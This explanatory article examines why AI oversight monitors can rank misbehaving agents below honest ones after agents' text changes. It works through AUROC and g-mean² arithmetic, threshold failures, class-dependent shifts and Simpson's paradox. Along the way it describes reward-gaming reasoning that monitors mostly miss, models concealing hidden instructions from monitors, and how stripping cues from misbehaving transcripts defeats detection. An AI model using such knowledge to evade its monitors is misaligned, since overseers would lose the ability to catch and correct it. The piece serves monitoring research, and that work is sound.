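# When oversight monitors perform worse than chance after the text they read changes

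## What a monitor measures and what "worse than chance" means

An oversight monitor is a program that reads what an AI agent produces and scores how likely the agent is to be misbehaving. The agent may be writing code, operating a computer or answering questions. Misbehaviour includes cheating on a test, deceiving the user or taking an unauthorised action. The monitor is usually a large language model, but it can also be a small statistical classifier. If the score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag, which may stop the action or bring in a person.

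A monitor can do worse than a coin toss, which carries no information about whether the agent misbehaved. The text a monitor reads changes when someone gives the agent a new instruction, rewords its output or trains it further. After such a change, a monitor that used to work can give misbehaving transcripts lower scores than honest ones. Researchers also report results as "below chance" when something else has happened, such as a monitor almost ceasing to raise flags. A few definitions and a little arithmetic distinguish the two cases.

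### What monitors read

A monitor's channel is whatever it reads. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists four channels: the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. A monitor can also read only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

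The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Older models wrote one when a user asked them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write one without being asked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this text to be informative. Training does not penalise the model for what it writes there, so the model has one less reason to make the text look better than its real reasoning. Training also favours whatever reasoning leads to a high-reward answer, so the text should contain reasoning the model actually used. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only actions and final outputs.

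Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had argued for the method some months earlier because a model that reasons in human language may reveal an intent to misbehave. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile.

Developers have since come to rely on monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, to block actions before they do harm. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that staff use inside AI companies. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) uses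 several monitors in sequence. It starts with probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. The study also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up. It bases this conclusion on two proxies it calls imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes.

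OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a single number cannot show whether a poor result comes from a weak monitor or from reasoning text that no reader could use.

### Two rates and a ranking

For a monitor that answers only yes or no, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving cases that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest cases that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest cases that it does not flag, which equals 1 − FPR. A monitor with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.09 flags three in four misbehaving transcripts and about one in eleven honest ones.

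Calculating either rate requires knowing which transcripts involve misbehaviour, and that knowledge has to come from outside the text the monitor reads. For example, if a coding agent may have cheated on the tests it could see, a second set of tests that it never saw can help show whether it did, providing an independent behavioural check. If an evaluator instead labels transcripts by reading the same reasoning as the monitor, the rates measure only how well the evaluator and the monitor agree.

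Most monitors give a graded score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags a case. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. To judge the scores independently of any one threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor gets 1, one that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every honest case above every misbehaving case gets 0.

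Half credit for ties keeps chance at 1/2 regardless of how many accounts are compared. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests systems that put a model's activations into words, places one true account of a conversation among K false ones. A judge who only picks one account produces many ties. Counting them as losses would put chance at 1/(K + 1), which changes with the number of false accounts.

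A yes-or-no flag is a score with two possible values, so the same definition covers it. Draw one misbehaving case and one honest case at random. The monitor ranks them correctly if it flags the first and passes the second, which happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). It ties them if it flags both or neither, with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Add the correct rankings to half the ties, and the products cancel:

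AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

A flag is worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5, exactly when its FPR is larger than its TPR, meaning it flags a larger share of honest cases than of misbehaving ones. A monitor can miss most misbehaviour without meeting this condition. For example, one that catches 2% of misbehaving cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones is nearly useless, but its AUROC is 0.505.

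The result also depends on which cases are compared. The line-up study computes an AUROC within each conversation and averages them, which in effect allows a different threshold for every conversation. A deployed monitor has one threshold for all conversations, so the right figure for it, according to the study, is the AUROC pooled across conversations.

### Threshold failure, collapse and reversal

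Suppose a monitor's scores average 70 on misbehaving transcripts and 40 on honest ones, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 (on a scale with no floor). A random misbehaving transcript then scores 30 points higher than a random honest one on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is 15 × √2, or about 21. The difference is positive 92% of the time, so AUROC is 0.92. An operator sets the threshold at 60.

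If the agents' text changes but the monitor keeps the same weights, prompt and threshold, three things could happen to the scores.

| Situation | Misbehaving mean | Honest mean | AUROC | Misbehaving cases flagged | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70 | 40 | 0.92 | 75% | 9% |
| Threshold failure | 35 | 5 | 0.92 | 5% | about 0% |
| Collapse | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 9% | 9% |
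| Reversal | 35 | 40 | 0.41 | 5% | 9% |

In a threshold failure, scores shift but the ranking of cases stays the same. Here, both means have dropped by 35 and AUROC is unchanged, but the monitor now catches only one in twenty misbehaving cases, down from fifteen in twenty. The failure is easy to fix once someone notices it, because lowering the threshold to 25 restores the old rates.

In a collapse, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of each. In a reversal, the mean score of misbehaving transcripts has dropped a little further, below the honest mean. Lowering the threshold to 25 would again catch 75% of misbehaving transcripts, but it would also flag 84% of honest ones. In this example, every other threshold also flags a larger share of honest transcripts than misbehaving ones. The word "reversal" applies only where AUROC is below 0.5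 by more than sampling error, since a small test set can produce 0.41 by luck.

The detection rate is 5% in both the threshold failure and the reversal, so you can't tell from that figure alone whether a monitor needs a new threshold or ranks its cases backwards. The false positive rate or the AUROC distinguishes the two. The causes also differ. The threshold failure came from a shift that affected both groups equally, whereas the reversal required a class-dependent change, one that affects misbehaving transcripts differently from honest ones.

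Real score distributions are messier, and a monitor can be better than chance on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose misbehaving scores average 45 with a standard deviation of 5, while honest scores still average 40 with a standard deviation of 15. The scores then have an AUROC of about 0.62, which is better than chance. But hardly any misbehaving scores reach 60, compared with 9% of honest scores, so flags at that threshold have an AUROC of about 0.46. A claim that a monitor is worse than chance therefore has to specify whether it concerns the scores or the flags at a particular threshold.

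Thresholds sometimes fail drastically. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports on an activation monitor for AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.92, as good as that of the invented monitor above. At the threshold calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of its targets and raised no false alarms. At the threshold for 10%, it caught 11% of its targets, still with no false alarms. An operator who looked only at the 5% result would have discarded a monitor with an excellent ranking.

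The same study shows that a monitor with a higher AUROC does not always perform better at a given threshold. In another of its data sets, an experimental training objective that focused on low false alarm rates lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% setting, however, the share of targets caught rose from 78% to 81%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The researchers found this exploratory result after looking at the test data, and a variant they fixed separately for the 5% setting did worse than the original. AUROC is the right measure for checking whether a ranking has reversed, but an operator choosing between two working monitors also needs their detection and false alarm rates at the threshold.

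### G-mean squared

Much of the research on chain-of-thought monitoring reports a different number, g-mean², which comes from OpenAI's evaluation work. In its plain form it is a product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how monitorability develops during reinforcement learning, uses this product as its main measure. The measure is named after the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. It is attractive because a monitor that flags everything (TNR of 0) or nothing (TPR of 0) scores 0, however common misbehaviour is in the test set.

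Chance has no single score on this scale. A monitor that flags at random at rate p has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p, so it scores p(1 − p). The familiar mark of 0.25 is the score at p = 0.5, when the monitor flags half of everything, and it is the highest score random flagging can reach. At p = 0.1 the score is 0.09, and at p = 0.02 it is about 0.02. All of these monitors have an AUROC of 0.5.

A cautious monitor can therefore score well under 0.25 and still distinguish misbehaving cases from honest ones better than chance. For example, a monitor with a TPR of 0.18, a detection rate that comes up again under training on flawed rewards, and a TNR of 0.95 has a product of 0.17. Although it misses most misbehaving cases, it flags them more than three times as often as honest ones (18% versus 5%), and the AUROC of its flag is 0.565, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

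A plain g-mean² above 0.25 proves that a flag does better than chance. Since TNR is 1 − FPR, the AUROC of a flag is (TPR + TNR)/2, the ordinary average of TPR and TNR. The g-mean is their geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average. If g-mean² is above 0.25, the g-mean is above 0.5, and so is the AUROC. Every reversed flag has a g-mean² below 0.25, but so do over-cautious monitors, over-eager monitors and monitors that guess one answer more often than the other.

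In the worked example, with the threshold left at 60, g-mean² falls from 0.68 to 0.05 in the threshold failure, 0.08 in the collapse and 0.04 in the reversal. The collapsed monitor scores highest of the three, even though it has lost all its information.

Low published scores often come from missed detections. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's own values covertly bias its answers and whether a monitor can detect this. For one task, the paper breaks its g-mean² into parts and finds true negative rates at or near 1 for every model, so nearly all the differences in score come from how much bias the monitor catches. Scores were much lower for all models when the monitor saw only the user-facing response, because the models seldom disclosed the bias there.

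*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gives a similar explanation for nudges that a prompt implies but does not state. In two of its settings, g-mean² is low because the monitor rarely answers yes, since the reasoning seldom shows the nudge at work. The study also found that g-mean² understated an improvement. Explicit nudges raised the detection rate by 46, 11 and 42 points in three settings, while g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. When the nudge is explicit, a model may refuse to follow it but still mention the instruction in its reasoning. The monitor counts the mention as influence, which lowers the true negative rate.

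Experiments of this kind, which OpenAI calls intervention evaluations, need one more correction. For example, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) added to medical questions a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong option. They then asked a monitor that read only the reasoning whether this nudge had influenced the answer. Some models would have chosen that option anyway, so counting those cases as missed detections would be unfair. Researchers therefore divide the raw flag rate by an estimate of the share of answers that the nudge caused, and cap the result at 1.

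That adjustment raises the score a monitor can get by guessing. Suppose 60% of answers match the nudge when it is present and 30% match without it. The nudge then accounts for half of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at random half the time has a raw TPR of 0.5, which the correction doubles to 1. Its true negative rate is 0.5 both with and without the nudge, so it can score 0.5 by guessing. An adjusted score above 0.25, such as 0.4, therefore does not prove that a monitor has detected anything.

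### How to read a plot that marks 0.25 as chance

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a suite of nine tasks to expose the limits of monitors that only read the chain of thought, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. Seven of the tasks have yes-or-no answers. The monitors were versions of GPT-5.2. Some gave only a verdict and others gave a confidence from 0 to 100, with or without a few labelled examples. The researchers compared these monitors with probes on activations and with a TF-IDF classifier, which counts characteristic words in the text. They set each trained method's threshold on a validation set and then froze it. They tested every method both on familiar material and "out of distribution", on data that had shifted.

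On average, the trained methods performed slightly better than the language models, though they had the advantage of many task-specific examples. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a conference paper on five of the same kinds of task, also finds that standard language-model monitors generalise poorly.

Plots in the suite shade the region where g-mean² is below 0.25 and label it below-chance performance. Several methods fall in this region. The AUROC plot's caption repeats the label, although chance for AUROC is 0.5.

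In the starkest case, the monitor reads part of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B, an open model, and predicts whether the reasoning will end within the next 100 tokens (word fragments). The researchers labeled each cutoff point by running 50 continuations from it, and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the test set for length, since longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end and a classifier could otherwise succeed by counting words. Probes reached AUROCs above 0.90 out of distribution, while the researchers report that the language models did worse than random.

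The language models mostly answered yes. Half of the test cases were positive, and the monitor that gave only a verdict after seeing examples answered yes to every case. It had a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and a g-mean² of 0, the lowest possible value. Its AUROC was 0.5, because a monitor that treats every case alike ranks positive cases neither above nor below negative ones.

The confidence monitors answered yes 93% of the time out of distribution, which was enough to put them in the shaded region regardless of which cases they flagged. If the unflagged 7% of a balanced test set are all true negatives, TNR is only 0.14, and g-mean² can be no higher. The AUROC of such a flag could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. A low g-mean² on this task therefore doesn't show whether the flag's AUROC was slightly above or slightly below the chance level of 0.5.

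The scores behind those flags ranked cases slightly better than chance on familiar material, where the confidence monitors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62. For the version without examples, the shift changed only the data the researchers used to tune the threshold, not the test cases. Its share of yes answers still rose from 76% to 93%, a small threshold failure in addition to a weak ranking.

Thresholds also explain much of what happens elsewhere in the suite. In one task, the methods had to predict whether a model's reasoning would leave it more or less confident than usual when a user asked afterwards. The trained methods learned from ethical dilemmas and were tested on mathematical puzzles, where their g-mean² fell almost to zero, though one probe still had an AUROC of 0.6. Another task used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model prone to despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The model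 had access to a command that would delete it, and the methods had to predict whether it would use the command next. Probes clearly beat the language models on g-mean², but AUROCs were similar, and Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap to poor threshold tuning.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, gives the sharpest contrast between familiar and shifted data. The training material came from Scruples, a collection of Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The methods had to detect whether Qwen agreed with a user's opinion because the user had stated it. The best monitor with examples scored 0.825 and a linear probe scored 0.809. On a new task, judging whether comments were sarcastic, g-mean² fell sharply. The researchers describe the monitors and probes as collapsing to chance, but AUROC held up better, and they attribute much of the fall to thresholds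 that did not transfer. A probe with this problem needs recalibration before anyone concludes that it has lost its signal.

The two measures can rank tasks in opposite orders. In a companion experiment, the nudge was a claim that "a Stanford professor" favoured a certain answer. Methods had a higher g-mean² but a markedly lower AUROC on this task than on sycophancy. Both tasks use the adjusted true positive rate, so 0.25 is not the right chance line for either. This makes a score of 0.46 on this scale less reassuring than it looks. The language model given no examples fell to that score from 0.77 when the questions changed to everyday physics.

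In one task, the methods had to classify a single chain of thought by whether Qwen was heading for its usual answer to a dilemma or a rare one. The text may contain little signal for this, and TF-IDF scored just below the chance line, with 0.246 on familiar questions and 0.241 on new ones. A monitor that is right slightly less than half the time on each class would score 0.241, with an AUROC of about 0.49. A monitor with a TPR of 0.30 and a TNR of 0.80 would score about the same, but its AUROC would be 0.55. The shading marks both as below chance, although the second is above it.

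## How a change in the text can reverse the ranking

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.2 is extracting a lot of information from the text. Anyone who knew about the reversal could invert its scores and get an AUROC of 0.8, whereas inverting the scores of a monitor at 0.5 would leave it at 0.5. Loss of information therefore can't explain a reversal on its own. The text must still distinguish honest agents from misbehaving ones, and the monitor must be interpreting the difference backwards.

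### Information lost and information misread

Suppose a change removes every trace of misbehaviour from an agent's text, and someone then rebuilds the monitor with full knowledge of how honest and misbehaving agents now write. The rebuilt monitor can always flag at random, which makes its TPR equal to its FPR. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this fact to prove that the best achievable curve of TPR against FPR never falls below the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The best rule scores each text by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is from a misbehaving agent than from an honest one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule with the same FPR has a higher TPR. This includes flagging at random, so the best rule's AUROC is at least 0.5.

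The guarantee covers only the likelihood ratio for the current text. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, complain that everybody describes ROC curves as lying above the diagonal but uses ones that do not. A frozen monitor at best closely approximates the likelihood ratio for the old text, so its ROC curve may fall below the diagonal once the text has changed.

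There is also a limit on how badly any monitor can do. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of attempts to tell machine-written text from human writing, describes an upper bound on AUROC that depends on how much the two kinds of text overlap. Let V be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in how often any feature, or combination of features, occurs in one kind and in the other. A flag is itself such a feature, so its TPR and FPR can differ by at most V. Adding up the area under the highest curve this allows gives

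AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

Reversing the scores gives the matching lower bound, 1/2 − V + V²/2. If V is 0.1, every monitor has an AUROC between 0.405 and 0.595. If V is 0, every monitor gets exactly 0.5. An AUROC of 0.19 requires V to be at least 0.38. Sampling error aside, an AUROC far below 0.5 therefore proves that honest and misbehaving agents still write quite differently.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out a similar result for reasoning text. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The first is more accurate by an amount δ, where

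0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that property. It can be zero but not negative, because an ideal monitor does no worse with more text.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. They may misjudge what the agent will do, given its reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or whether the resulting output counts as misbehaviour, which they call elicitation error. The information gap depends on the monitor as well as the text. If an agent reasoned in a private code, outside monitors would have a large gap, but a copy of the same agent acting as the monitor would have none. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, since current models are poor at hiding their reasoning in code. One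 of their examples is a monitor distracted by a misleading rationalisation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it.

When the text carries little information, a small misjudgement is enough to reverse the verdicts. Suppose an ideal monitor would put the probability of misbehaviour at 60% for half of the transcripts and 40% for the other half, and a real monitor instead puts these probabilities at 49% and 51%. Each estimate is only 11 points out, but the real monitor flags the wrong half. Its TPR is 0.4 and its FPR is 0.6, so its flag has an AUROC of 0.4, where the ideal monitor's would have 0.6. Anwar and colleagues show that misjudgement can lower a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2ε), where ε is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set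 of probabilities is from another. In this example ε is 0.024, which allows a loss of up to 22 points, and the actual loss is 20.

### How much misbehaviour has to lose its cues

Monitors depend on cues in the text they read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that models that exploit flaws in their reward or fall for a malicious instruction often say so openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Suppose a monitor flags any transcript containing such a phrase. Its TPR is the share of misbehaving transcripts that contain one, and its FPR is the share of honest transcripts that do. If the monitor is frozen, it keeps flagging these phrases after the agents' writing changes. The ranking then reverses only if the phrases have become more common in honest transcripts than in misbehaving ones.

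A change in the text can reverse the ranking only if it affects the classes differently. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of change for classifiers in general. In its setup, the input depends on the class and on one other known variable. Only the frequency of that variable's values within each class changes, while the frequency of each class and the way the input depends on the class and the variable stay the same. In monitoring, the variable could be the length of the reasoning, or whether the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut.

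The simplest class-dependent change affects only misbehaving transcripts. Suppose it removes the cues from a share c of them, picked without regard to whether the monitor would have flagged them. The monitor flags this cleaned text at a rate f, and flags the remaining misbehaving transcripts as often as before. The new true positive rate is

new TPR = (1 − c) × TPR + c × f

Honest transcripts have not changed, so the FPR stays where it was. The flag is reversed when the new TPR is below the FPR, which rearranges to

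c > (TPR − FPR) / (TPR − f), with f < FPR

This condition is hard to meet if the monitor starts out good. With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and an f of 0.02, the threshold is 0.80/0.88, so about 91% of misbehaving transcripts must lose their cues before the flag does worse than chance.

| Original TPR | FPR | Flag rate on cleaned text (f) | Share that must be cleaned for a reversal | AUROC of the flag if all are cleaned |
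|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 91% | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 38% | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no share is enough | 0.50 |

A modest change in the text is enough to make a monitor that was barely better than chance perform worse than chance. A monitor with many false alarms can also fall below chance, and can fall further.

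The last row shows why f has to be below the FPR. For the ranking to reverse, cleaned misbehaviour must look more innocent to the monitor than ordinary honest work. If it only imitates honest reasoning and looks the same, the monitor collapses to chance, even when every misbehaving transcript is clean. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports something close to this collapse. A monitor flags only 18% of the transcripts in which a model games its reward, because the reasoning keeps discussing the stated task. Instructed concealment can have a similar effect. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two models hide a harmless secret instruction so well that a monitor's suspicion scores match those for reasoning with no secret instruction.

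Even when f is below the FPR, cleaning can't push a good monitor far below chance. The AUROC is lowest when every misbehaving transcript is clean and none are flagged. It is then (1 − FPR)/2, or 0.45 for a monitor with a 10% FPR. In the main example, the flag's AUROC is 0.55 when 80% of misbehaving transcripts are clean and 0.46 when all of them are. With a small test set, it would be hard to distinguish any value in that range from chance.

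Under these assumptions, the ranking cannot reverse if the same change also affects honest agents. Suppose it cleans a share c of the transcripts in each class, and the monitor flags cleaned text at rate f regardless of who wrote it. The difference between TPR and FPR then shrinks to (1 − c) times its old value, so it reaches zero when c is 1 and never changes sign. Cleaning 91% of all transcripts would leave the example monitor with an AUROC of 0.54, slightly above chance. Cleaning 91% of only the misbehaving agents' transcripts would bring it to about chance, the point below which the ranking reverses.

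Collapse to chance should therefore be more common than reversal. A monitor's performance moves towards chance when a change affects everyone's writing or when misbehaviour reads like honest work. Cleaning alone can cause a reversal only if it is nearly complete, mainly affects misbehaving agents, and leaves their text looking more innocent than the honest agents' text.

The derivation assumes that the change is as likely to affect transcripts the monitor would have missed as those it would have flagged, which may make reversal look harder than it is. If the change affects only transcripts the monitor would have flagged, the new TPR is TPR − c + cf, and the threshold for reversal becomes (TPR − FPR)/(1 − f), or about 82% in the main example. Such a selective change is plausible when training penalises whatever the monitor flags.

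### Honest agents that mention the shortcut

The more fundamental cause of reversal is a rise in the false positive rate. For example, a coding agent might be able to pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. An honest agent may consider this, write that it would be cheating, and fix the program properly, while a dishonest agent may hard-code the answers without comment. A monitor that looks for mentions of cheating will flag the honest agent and miss the dishonest one.

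With a TPR of 0.04 and an FPR of 0.30, the flag's AUROC is (1 + 0.04 − 0.30)/2, or 0.37. The monitor flags honest agents more than seven times as often as misbehaving ones. If the FPR had stayed at 0.10, the same TPR would have given an AUROC of 0.47, so most of the drop below 0.5 comes from the additional false alarms.

The FPR can reach 0.30 even if most honest agents never mention the shortcut. Let h be the share of honest transcripts that name the shortcut in order to reject it, and g the rate at which the monitor flags those transcripts. The condition for a reversal becomes

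(1 − c) × TPR + c × f < (1 − h) × FPR + h × g

Suppose g is 0.9, so the monitor treats a rejected shortcut just like an accepted one. If a quarter of honest agents mention the shortcut, the FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the share of misbehaving transcripts that must lose their cues for the ranking to reverse falls from 91% to 68%.

Honest agents mentioning the shortcut is not enough to reverse the ranking. If the TPR stays at 0.9, an FPR of 0.30 still gives the flag an AUROC of 0.80. The ranking reverses only if misbehaving agents stop mentioning the shortcut while honest agents continue or begin to mention it.

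How much this matters depends on how well the monitor understands the text. A monitor that counts suspicious words has a high g, because the words are the same whether the agent accepts or rejects the shortcut. A capable language model can usually tell the difference. If it flags 30% of the transcripts in which the agent rejects the shortcut, the FPR rises to just 0.15, and a TPR of 0.04 gives an AUROC of 0.445. Better understanding makes the reversal smaller, but it doesn't restore the cues that misbehaving agents no longer provide.

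Real monitors raise false alarms of this kind too. In the earlier experiments, they did so when models mentioned an explicit nudge but refused to follow it. Experimental design can also encourage monitors to rely on such mentions. Yan and Hewitt point out that when researchers induce cheating with a cue in the prompt, the model's reasoning often repeats the cue. A monitor can then score well by checking for that repetition, so a good score is no evidence that it would correctly clear an honest agent that also repeats the cue. Yan and Hewitt avoid this problem by giving the same prompts to a model trained on a flawed reward and a model trained on the correct one.

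### Two styles of writing in one pool

A monitor can also fall below chance on a whole collection of transcripts while ranking every transcript correctly against others written in the same style. Suppose a monitor gives higher scores to verbose reasoning, perhaps because longer text contains more phrases that could look suspicious. In verbose text, honest transcripts score 60 and misbehaving ones score 70. In terse text, they score 10 and 20. Every misbehaving transcript outscores every honest one in the same style, so the AUROC within each style is 1.0.

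Now suppose that 90% of honest agents write verbosely and 90% of misbehaving agents write tersely. We can find the pooled AUROC by drawing one misbehaving transcript and one honest transcript at random and considering the four possible pairs of styles.

| Misbehaving transcript | Honest transcript | Probability of this pair | Scores | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Verbose | 0.09 | 70 against 60 | Yes |
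| Verbose | Terse | 0.01 | 70 against 10 | Yes |
| Terse | Terse | 0.09 | 20 against 10 | Yes |
| Terse | Verbose | 0.81 | 20 against 60 | No |

The correctly ranked pairs add up to a pooled AUROC of 0.19. This is much further below chance than cleaning could push the flag of a monitor with few false alarms, and it can happen without the monitor getting any worse at ranking transcripts of the same style. Separate thresholds of 65 for verbose text and 15 for terse text would still classify every transcript correctly.

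More generally, let a be the share of honest agents who write verbosely and b the share of misbehaving agents who write tersely. The monitor misranks only the pairs that match a verbose honest agent with a terse misbehaving one, so the pooled AUROC is 1 − ab. It drops below 0.5 when ab exceeds 0.5, which requires each share to exceed about 71% if the two are equal. If both classes have the same mix of styles, then b is 1 − a, and the pooled AUROC is at least 0.75. A shift towards terse writing that affected both classes equally could make an operator's threshold unreliable, but it could not reverse this ranking.

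Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) gives a medical example in which a new treatment has a higher survival rate than the old one among men and among women, but a lower rate among all patients combined. This can happen if doctors give the new treatment mostly to the group that is less likely to survive. In the monitoring example, writing style corresponds to the patient's sex.

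*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) splits the overall correlation between two quantities into a part from differences between groups and a part from differences within them. It shows that the sign reverses if and only if the two parts have opposite signs and the between-group part is larger in magnitude. In the example above, with equal numbers of honest and misbehaving transcripts, the between-style part is −0.79 and the within-style part is +0.08, so the overall correlation between score and misbehaviour is −0.71. The between-style part is larger because style accounts for 98% of the variance in the scores.

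*A Unified Theory of Scale* notes that in Simpson's own example, an association present in every subgroup vanished from the combined table, rather than reversing, because the two parts cancelled exactly. Similarly, a monitor can rank transcripts perfectly within each style and still have a pooled AUROC of 0.5, which looks like a total loss of information. An evaluator can't tell from the pooled figure alone whether the monitor has lost the information or pooling has hidden it.

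Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) shows how pooling can inflate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), using an artificial map of scattered points. The horizontal coordinate appears to separate dense regions from sparse ones, with an AUC of 0.73 over the whole map. Within the map's two subregions the AUCs are 0.47 and 0.50, so the coordinate has no predictive value in either. A monitor could likewise score 0.73 just by telling two environments apart, if most of the misbehaving transcripts in its test set came from one and most of the honest transcripts from the other. With a different mix of environments, the same monitor could rank transcripts worse than chance.

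### Shortcut learning and Colored MNIST

Machine learning researchers studied classifiers that depend on the wrong cue well before anyone monitored chains of thought. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one demonstration, a small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. When position no longer depends on shape, its performance falls to chance.

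This is a collapse, because the cue has become uninformative. A reversal requires the cue to become informative in the opposite direction, as in a well-known experiment by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each image by whether its digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that read the digits perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

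During training, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, and ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour. It classified 87.4% of the training images correctly, but only 17.1% of the test images. A classifier using only colour would have averaged 85% and 10%. Because the two labels are about equally common, the network's test accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.17 for its yes-or-no answers. The digits were still as legible as before, and a network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test, close to the maximum possible.

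Arjovsky and colleagues designed the experiment to test a training method that looks for rules that hold equally well in several environments. Their method reached 66.9% accuracy on the reversed test images but lowered accuracy on the training images to 70.8%. However, the method is unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) documents failures in variations on the same task, and when Galstyan and colleagues tried the published code on their own coloured digits, it did no better than ordinary training.

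Galstyan and colleagues compared the effects of a missing cue and a reversed one. They trained networks on images of the digits 5, 6 and 9, giving each digit its own two colours. They then tested the networks on images with the same colours, images with colours the networks had never seen, and images with the familiar colours moved to different digits. An ordinary network classified the first set perfectly. Its accuracy was sometimes better than random with unseen colours, but always worse than random when the colours pointed to the wrong digit, even though the digits were equally legible.

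The analogy with monitors is limited because these networks learned their cue from thousands of labelled images, while a language model prompted to act as a monitor may never have trained on labelled transcripts. The language model gets its cues from its general training and its instructions, and it can weigh many of them at once, so the whole score does not necessarily reverse when one cue does. Small classifiers fitted to labelled examples, such as probes on activations, are much more like the coloured-digit networks.

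Good results on familiar data offer little reassurance about those detectors. With Galstyan and colleagues' own training method, the version that did best on familiar colours was right 100% of the time on them but only 34% of the time on swapped colours, about what guessing among three digits would give. Another version scored 96% on both. Anyone choosing between them by their results on familiar colours would have picked the one that relied on colour. The problem is most severe under aliasing, when two labels agree on every training example, because those examples cannot show which label a detector has learned.

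## Instructions to keep something out of the reasoning

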